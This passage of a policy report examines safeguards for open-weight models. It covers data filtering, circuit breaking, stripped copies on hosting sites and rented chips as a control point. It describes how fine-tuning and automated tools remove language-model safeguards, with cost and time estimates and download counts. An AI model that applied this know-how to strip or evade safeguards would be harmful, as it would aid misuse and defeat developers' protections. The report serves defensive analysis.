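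The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, but these models still had much less of that knowledge than the unfiltered one. By comparison, O'Brien and colleagues note that earlier safety training had generally failed within a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning, and that several hundred steps could undo any existing technique.

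They also compared filtering with circuit breaking, a form of tamper-resistant training that teaches a finished model to scramble its own internal processing of a subject, so that it keeps the knowledge but can't use it. Circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering until someone changed the model. Fine-tuning it on ordinary Wikipedia text brought the dangerous knowledge back, so a user could break this safeguard by accident. The filtered models learned nothing dangerous from the same text.

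Researchers have had some success with tamper-resistant training for image models. Kamachee and colleagues cite a 2025 method that kept an image model from relearning sexual content through 2,500 steps of fine-tuning but still let it learn from harmless images. They consider most current methods of this kind brittle.

The attack that filtering survived took about 17 hours on two chips, or 34 hours of chip time, which would cost about $70 at the hourly rate in Anthropic's figures for GLM-5.3. Anthropic's team used about 65 times as much chip time to strip that model's safeguards. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because teaching a much larger model would cost far more than teaching one with 6.9 billion parameters. Still, the study shows that filtering withstands an attack on a hobbyist's budget, though it doesn't show what budget would defeat it.

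Filtering's second weakness is that a filtered model can still use information it is given. In tests by O'Brien and colleagues, a filtered model used a passage containing the answer about as well as an unfiltered model did. An agent that can search the web could therefore find some of what its developer left out of the training data. Circuit breaking helped, and combining it with filtering protected better than either alone, but none of the models withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together. The researchers argue that a model that depends on searching adds limited uplift, since a person could run the same search. That holds for finding a document but less so for understanding it, where a novice needs the most help.

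The researchers also trained models on deliberately false biology. This did not improve on filtering, and it often increased the models' knowledge of the subject.

### Where filtering has worked less well

Casper and colleagues report in *Open Technical Problems* that filtering proved ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss, the main counterexample. Developers rarely say how much data they removed or how much computing they used to do it, so outsiders can't easily tell why one attempt worked and another failed. Part of the explanation may be that OpenAI's testers let their altered model browse the web, since O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering did not stop their own models from using information supplied to them.

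In their review of the studies so far, Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering builds durable safeguards when developers remove a whole scientific field from the training data. They find that it works less well for narrow topics within a field, or for tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to comply. Kyle O'Brien and Stephen Casper led the *Deep Ignorance* study and co-wrote the review, so its conclusion about whole fields rests partly on their own work. They acknowledge that their filter also removed many harmless documents.

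A larger model may learn a subject from fewer documents, so the few that slip past a filter could matter more. An experiment from early 2026 gives some reassurance. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. Filtering had a greater effect on larger models. In their largest model, it was equivalent to cutting the computing spent on learning medicine by a factor of 7,000, though that model was still far smaller than GLM-5.3.

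Cybersecurity is harder to filter because attackers and defenders need the same knowledge. Someone who repairs a flaw has to understand how an intruder would use it, and the staff at Hugging Face needed a model that could read an attacker's commands. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question. Filtering out virology hardly affects a programmer, but filtering out everything about software flaws would make a model worse at writing safe software.

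Much of GLM-5.3's skill also came from practice. Z.ai trained it to find vulnerabilities by having it work through cyber tasks in controlled environments, and filtering a model's training text would not remove what it learns that way. A developer could skip the practice, at least on exploit writing, and publish a model that is good at finding and fixing flaws but mediocre at attacking them. Z.ai chose to include the practice, and had a reason to, since it advertised the model as a tool for defenders.

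Filtering therefore looks most promising for biology, where the worst-case harm is also largest and hardest to repair, and least promising for cyberattacks, where open models have advanced fastest.

### What friction can do

Data filtering makes misuse harder and more expensive, but not impossible. Such obstacles clearly help with deepfakes, but they help prevent a rare catastrophe only if the people who would cause it give up.

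If n people each have a chance p of succeeding at a catastrophic attack, and their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If 100 people each have an independent 1 per cent chance of success, the probability P that at least one succeeds is about 63 per cent. If friction stops 90 of them at random, P falls to about 10 per cent.

Suppose instead that 10 of the hundred are skilled, with a 10 per cent chance each, and the other 90 have no chance at all. The average is still 1 per cent. If friction deters only the 90 who would have failed anyway, the danger does not change.

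| Who is trying | Nobody stopped | 90 stopped at random | The 90 least able stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people with a 1% chance each | 63% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 people with a 10% chance each, 90 with none | 65% | 10% | 65% |

The usual worry is that persistence and skill tend to go together, so real friction works like the bottom right-hand cell. That is probably right for cyberattacks, since someone who can retrain a large language model is likely to be good at breaking into networks too.

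In biology, skill at retraining models and skill at laboratory work are more separate. A person with years of laboratory experience may have no idea how to retrain a model. If skill with models is a poor predictor of laboratory skill, friction stops would-be attackers more or less regardless of their laboratory skill, and the table's middle column is the better guide. A group could still combine both skills, as Aum Shinrikyo's recruits combined several. A lone scientist could also download a copy that someone else had already altered, so the effort of retraining a filtered model protects people only until someone shares the result.

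If a few people make most deepfakes, friction also reduces them less than the number of people it deters suggests. For example, if ten users out of a hundred make half the images, deterring the other ninety only halves the harm. Kamachee and colleagues' evidence from digital piracy concerns casual users and is little guide to the most determined ones.

### What one careful developer can achieve

The "cat-out-of-the-bag" objection to all these measures is that one company's precautions achieve little while others release unsafe models. A column on the security site Lawfare makes a version of this argument for language models, calling the effort to keep dangerous models from criminals "an unwinnable battle". It argues that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone has a model as capable as Mythos 5 on a computer at their desk, and should put less effort into guardrails and export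 bans and more into securing their own systems.

Besides citing the piracy evidence, Kamachee and colleagues reply that safeguards prevent accidental harm and keep abusive uses from coming to seem normal. They also help with legal enforcement, because someone who has worked to get around a safeguard can hardly claim it was a mistake.

Their strongest point is that early choices about training data have lasting effects. LAION-5B, a public collection of web images, appeared in March 2022. Researchers found child sexual abuse material in it in December 2023, and its makers published a cleaned version in August 2024. By then developers had trained many models on the original, including early versions of Stable Diffusion that people still use. Had LAION cleaned the data at the start, every one of those models would have benefited, whatever their developers intended.

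Stable Diffusion 2.0 shows that a company can make its own model much less useful for abuse. But people already had version 1.5 on their computers, and Kamachee and colleagues do not claim that the total amount of abuse fell. A careful release can't stop people from using a less safe model that is already in circulation and good enough for abuse.

Open models good enough to make fake nudes have been available for years, but whether there is a good enough open language model depends on the task. Dozens can write a convincing phishing message, so one more careful developer makes no difference. For working exploits, no open model was as good as GLM-5.3 before the end of August 2026. If Z.ai had withheld that ability, the best alternative would have been Kimi K3, which scored about half as well on ExploitBench. The objection that attackers can use another open model is therefore weakest when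 a model would be the first of its kind to be open, though a rival may be only months away. Friction does least to stop the people who could cause the most harm with such a model, so its developer needs something stronger than refusals.

Filtering biology out of training data is cheap enough that a developer can do it without waiting for rivals to agree. To learn whether the filtering has achieved anything, the developer would hire a skilled team to restore the missing knowledge and publish how much money and time that took. The team would then bring the best unfiltered open model available up to the same standard and publish the same figures. An attacker will choose whichever model takes less money and time. If that is the unfiltered model, filtering the new one has not yet protected anybody from that attacker, though it would begin to if other developers also filtered their models.

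## Modified copies, the sites that host them and the hardware they need

An attacker who wants a language model without safeguards can usually download a copy that someone else has already modified. The same was true of image models, and the second lesson people draw from them is that derivative models cause most of the harm. If that holds for text, the websites that host derivatives are a good place to intervene. Most of the evidence is counts of files and downloads, which show how easily people can get a tool but not how they use it.

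### Adapters that depict one person

Civitai says its users trained 446,000 adapters on the site in 2024, according to Kamachee and colleagues. That total covers every subject. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) looked for models made to depict real people. By the end of 2024, users had tagged 34,439 models on Civitai as "Celebrity", and people had downloaded them 14.9 million times, or about 433 times each. Four fifths of these models were LoRA adapters. One of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

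Many creators said they had used as few as 20 photographs to make a model. According to one tutorial, it could be done in 15 minutes on a computer with 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, which the best home graphics cards have. But far more people download these models than make them. Only 2,804 users had uploaded any, an average of about 5,300 downloads per uploader. Half of them had uploaded just one model, while one user had uploaded 975.

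Hawkins and colleagues found that 96 per cent of deepfake models target women, based on 2,083 models they labelled by hand rather than the whole collection. These models were versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux. Deepfake models accounted for 8.5 per cent of the Stable Diffusion downloads they studied on Civitai and 21 per cent of the Flux downloads. By December 2024, 44 per cent of new Flux adapters on the site depicted identifiable people.

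Video models are more concentrated. Wan 2.x accounted for 62 per cent of the search results for sexual models on Civitai and its archive, but also 41 per cent of those for non-sexual ones. Among finished videos on Civitai, it accounted for 94 per cent of the explicit ones and 91 per cent of the rest. Much of the concentration therefore reflects Wan's general popularity. Offenders mostly use what everyone else uses, so the developer of a popular model has more influence over abuse than the developer of an unpopular one.

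None of these figures shows what share of abusive images came from derivatives, since a downloaded model can make one picture or a million. The claim is still plausible for images because the original models can reproduce few private people's faces, and some draw naked bodies badly. Adapters add these abilities, which offenders want.

### What Civitai's ban changed

Until May 2025, Civitai prohibited sexual pictures of real people but allowed models that could make them if the sample images on the model's page were tame. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* described the site as a critical resource for people making non-consensual pornography. Civitai then banned all models of real people and gave uploaders a short time before removing their work.

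Users had already begun organising on Discord to save the roughly 5,000 models that 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* later found on Hugging Face. Hugging Face prohibits content published without the consent of the people it shows, yet some of the models stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated removal requests. In July 2025 Tensor.Art, another site for sharing image models, temporarily restricted pornographic and celebrity models under the same pressure from payment processors that Civitai faced, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

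The 5,000 reuploads often cited as proof that takedowns fail are only about 15 per cent of the 34,439 models that Hawkins and colleagues had counted a few months earlier. Some of the others survive on the archive site and on private computers, but a casual user would still have found it much harder to get a model of a particular actress after the takedowns.

The trade continued after the ban. In May 2026, Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for seven words that often signal sexual deepfakes or child abuse material, and found over 29,000 models. A suggestive name doesn't prove what a model is for, but the number is too large to dismiss.

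### How many stripped language models there are

Counts of language models with their safeguards removed vary because groups have counted different things. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) searched more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face and found 11,598 without safeguards. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) studied 8,608. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reported over 6,000 labelled "abliterated", up from about 600 in 2024.

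For the period from January 2024 to early March 2026, 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 models whose safeguards had been deliberately removed and 8,164 compressed versions of such models, which others had made to run on ordinary computers. These totals are approximate because a language model sorted the search results and nobody checked a sample by hand.

| Study | What it counted | Number |
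|---|---|---|
| Hawkins and colleagues | Models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, to December 2024 | 34,439 |
| Lin and colleagues | Stripped language models on Hugging Face, to March 2025 | 11,598 |
| 10a Labs | Stripped originals on Hugging Face, January 2024 to March 2026 | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs | Compressed copies of stripped models, same period | 8,164 |
| Michigan Public | Models labelled "abliterated" on Hugging Face, May 2026 | Over 6,000 |

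Production sped up after a free tool that automates the removal came out in late 2025. 10a Labs counted about 89 new originals a month before the tool's release and 338 a month after it. The chief executive of an AI security company told Michigan Public that the work once required a senior specialist at a leading lab and now requires an internet connection and a $400 laptop.

Stripped copies also appear quickly. According to Engenious, a company blog, Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B on Friday 14 August 2026, someone posted a stripped version the next day, and a version compressed for home computers followed on Sunday. By Monday the Saturday copy had 4,285 downloads. Altered versions of GLM-5.3, a far larger model, also appeared within days.

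As with image models, most modified copies are based on a few popular families. Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen each account for roughly 30 per cent of the repositories that 10a Labs found. The share of new repositories based on Chinese models rose from 1 per cent in early 2024 to 55 per cent in the second quarter of 2025, and has since been close to half. 10a Labs attributes this to Qwen's availability, not to any preference for Chinese models.

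The sizes of the modified models are more reassuring. About 41 per cent of the repositories hold models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which run on a laptop. People mostly remove the safeguards from models they can use at home, and those models could not help someone cause a catastrophe.

### One copy serves everyone

An adapter for one woman's face is useless for targeting another, so offenders need many adapters, and the number available gives some idea of how many people are exposed. Removing a language model's safeguards usually adds no new subject matter. It lets the model answer questions it was already able to answer. The same file serves a fraudster, a novelist and a would-be terrorist, so even a thousand stripped versions of one model add little to the danger of the first.

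The download figures are consistent with this difference. Lin and colleagues counted an average of 15,461 downloads per stripped language model, about 36 times the average for celebrity models on Civitai. The two sites may count downloads differently, and a few files dominate the average for language models. The tenth most popular stripped model had 2.6 million downloads.

The difference also affects what a takedown achieves. Suppose a host finds and removes each copy of a model with probability q, independently of the others, and there are m copies. The chance that at least one copy survives is

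P = 1 − q^m

A stripped original has 2.4 compressed copies on average, or 3.4 versions including the original. If the host removes 90 per cent of versions, the chance that at least one version of a model survives is about 30 per cent. The most prolific producer's 192 originals have about 1,800 compressed copies, or 10.4 versions per model, which raises the chance to 67 per cent. Even if the host removed 99 per cent of versions, a typical model from this producer would have a 10 per cent chance of surviving.

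A host that removed nine in ten deepfake adapters would have made it harder to target most of the people depicted. Removing the same share of stripped language models would leave about 1,000 of the 3,471 originals available in some form, and a user needs only one good model.

Real takedowns are not independent. Three accounts made 52 per cent of the compressed copies, so a host could remove thousands of files by closing those accounts. One of the three, which made 936 copies, has disappeared from Hugging Face since 10a Labs collected its data. Another has converted more than 26,000 models, of which only 6 per cent are stripped, so closing it would mostly inconvenience people who have done nothing wrong.

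Hosts also have less reason to act against stripped language models. A model that makes fake nudes of a particular actress has no innocent use, but the chief executive quoted by Michigan Public says stripped language models help with security research and catching criminals. In the sample of 1,643 programs built on stripped models, 10a Labs classed 25 per cent as explicitly malicious, including hacking and fraud tools. The other 75 per cent could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. Hugging Face had flagged only 16.5 per cent of the stripped models that Lin and colleagues found, and a flag just marks a page as not suitable for all audiences.

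The contrast between media and text has exceptions. Software that digitally undresses people in photographs doesn't need a separate adapter for each victim, so every user can use the same copy, and banning models of named people doesn't affect it. Some people also train language models for particular crimes. But when 10a Labs examined hacking programs, it found mostly ordinary applications built on models with their safeguards removed. The applications' malicious purpose came from their instructions and connected tools.

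### Who depends on a host

Most people who misuse models depend on others to prepare them. In the same study, the number of new programs using stripped models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The rise began before the surge in stripped models and coincided with the growth of Ollama, which lets users install a model with one command. Convenience seems to have mattered more than supply, which suggests that hosts could discourage many casual users by making stripped models harder to find and install.

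A capable group has little need for a site that hosts modified copies. At most, a takedown would make the group pay to produce its own, which for GLM-5.3 costs between about $1,200 and $4,400 in computing by Anthropic's and Vonk's figures. That would not deter anyone planning an attack that could kill thousands, so takedowns reduce the volume of misuse much more than they reduce the worst case.

Removing modified copies could matter a great deal when the attacker is a lone biologist who can't alter a model and depends on somebody else's copy. A hacker may not need a modified copy, because GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 helped testers with attacks just as their developers released them. A rule aimed at modified copies would miss any misuse of the original models.

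Modified copies are likely to matter most where the original model refuses reliably and the user can't undo the refusal. This is more true of biology than of cyberattacks, provided that the developer has trained the model to refuse.

### Models too large for a home computer

Stable Diffusion ran on a home graphics card, so an offender needed nobody else's equipment. The strongest open language models are much larger. The memory needed to hold a model is roughly

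memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

GLM-5.3 has about 754 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 1.5 terabytes, more than sixty times the memory of a 24-gigabyte card, and APXML estimates that running the model takes 16 of Nvidia's H200 chips. *Kimi K3*, Moonshot's description of its model, reports 2.8 trillion parameters. Only 104 billion are active at a time, which saves computation but not much memory, because the computer needs quick access to all 2.8 trillion. Even in Moonshot's compact format, which uses about half a byte per parameter, the file is about 1.4 terabytes.

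*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) argues that publishing a model does not make it accessible, because people also need equipment, skill and usable software. It puts the price of an H200 GPU at about $32,000 in early 2025. Sixteen would cost about half a million dollars, not including servers. This supports Lambert's point that weights are of limited use to an attacker who lacks computing power.

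Renting the chips is much cheaper than buying them. Vonk's estimate for stripping the safeguards from GLM-5.3 implies a price of $2 an hour per chip. At that rate, sixteen chips would cost $32 an hour, or about $770 a day, though H200s may cost more. Marketplaces advertise this service openly. For example, Vast.ai's page *Kimi K3* offers developers suitable machines on demand. Adam Hadley, director of Tech Against Terrorism, calls the size of these models "a logistics barrier rather than a safety property" in CTC Sentinel (2026).

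### Hosting firms as a control point

The need to rent puts a company between most attackers and the largest models, which was not the case with Stable Diffusion. How much that company can see depends on what it sells. A firm that runs the model and charges by the word can read requests, refuse some of them and close accounts, much like the developer of a closed model. A firm that rents out bare chips knows who is paying, how many chips they use and for how long, but it normally can't see which model is running or what the customer asks it.

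The size of the bill also reveals little. Each of the Firefox attacks cost $1,000, which at $2 per chip hour buys 500 chip hours, or 31 hours on 16 chips. That is an ordinary order from a small software company. Checks on customers' identities would help investigators after an attack and might deter some people, but they would seldom reveal an attack in progress.

Hadley wants firms that run models for others to proportionately check customers who use stripped models at scale. Khawam argues that export controls can still work after a model's release, but only at the right chokepoints. Both proposals depend on requiring firms to cooperate, and most currently face no such requirement. Hadley warned in July of a stripped frontier model running as a service from a permissive country. By September a startup in Palo Alto, California, was selling access to a stripped GLM-5.3, according to Gizmodo's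 *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*. No federal rule prevented this, and the government's voluntary scheme for checking new models exempts open ones.

The startup says its models will still refuse to write about child sexual abuse or self-harm. The operator of a service can add new limits to a stripped model, but nobody can impose them on a downloaded copy. Payment processors helped push Civitai into banning models of real people, and they could put similar pressure on a business selling stripped models. A service that took cryptocurrency and operated abroad could escape much of that pressure.

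Smaller models weaken the control point further. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 Flash, which has 320 billion parameters, under a licence that allows almost any use. According to APXML's *GLM-5.3 Flash*, it needs eight H200 chips instead of sixteen, and its listed price is about a ninth of the larger model's. Developers can make much smaller models through distillation. Solaiman and colleagues note that versions of DeepSeek's R1 with 8 billion parameters run on a personal computer. These are much weaker than the original, but an attacker only needs a model that is good enough at one task. The $20 attack on Chrome, for example, used a smaller version of GLM-5.3.

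If the number of chips needed for a given level of ability halved every year, a job that needs 16 chips today would need one in four years. If it halved every six months, the job would need one in two years. The hardware requirement therefore lets governments and hosting firms see some of the most dangerous use for a time, but it is not a lasting barrier. That time matters most for biology, where defences take years to build.

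### Evidence on whether derivatives matter as much for text

To learn whether modified copies cause most of the harm from open-weight language models, investigators would need to record, for each serious case, whether the offender used an unmodified model, downloaded a copy with its safeguards removed, or removed the safeguards themselves. Counting more files on Hugging Face would not show this. Cases involving downloaded copies would suggest action by the sites that host them, while cases involving unmodified models would suggest action by developers whose models refuse too little. Cases where offenders removed the safeguards themselves would favour safeguards that are hard to remove, such as filtered training data.

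The proportions would probably differ by crime, and a single overall percentage would not show this. For example, if 80 per cent of fraud cases involved downloaded copies and most network intrusions involved unmodified models, hosts could do a lot about fraud but little about intrusions.

Hugging Face could also learn from the disappearance of the account with 936 compressed copies. Researchers could check how many of those models are still available elsewhere, how long replacements took to appear and whether total downloads of stripped models fell. If nearly every model returned within a week and total downloads did not change, takedowns would be of little use even against casual users. A lasting fall in downloads would justify closing accounts devoted to stripped models, though it would not show what happened to the most determined users.

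Firms that run models for paying customers have the best view of what people do with stripped copies. They could publish how many customers use stripped models and how many use the originals, and how often they close accounts in each group for abuse. A much higher closure rate among users of stripped models would be the first direct evidence that derivatives matter for text as they do for images. Similar rates would suggest that the original models' refusals made little difference.
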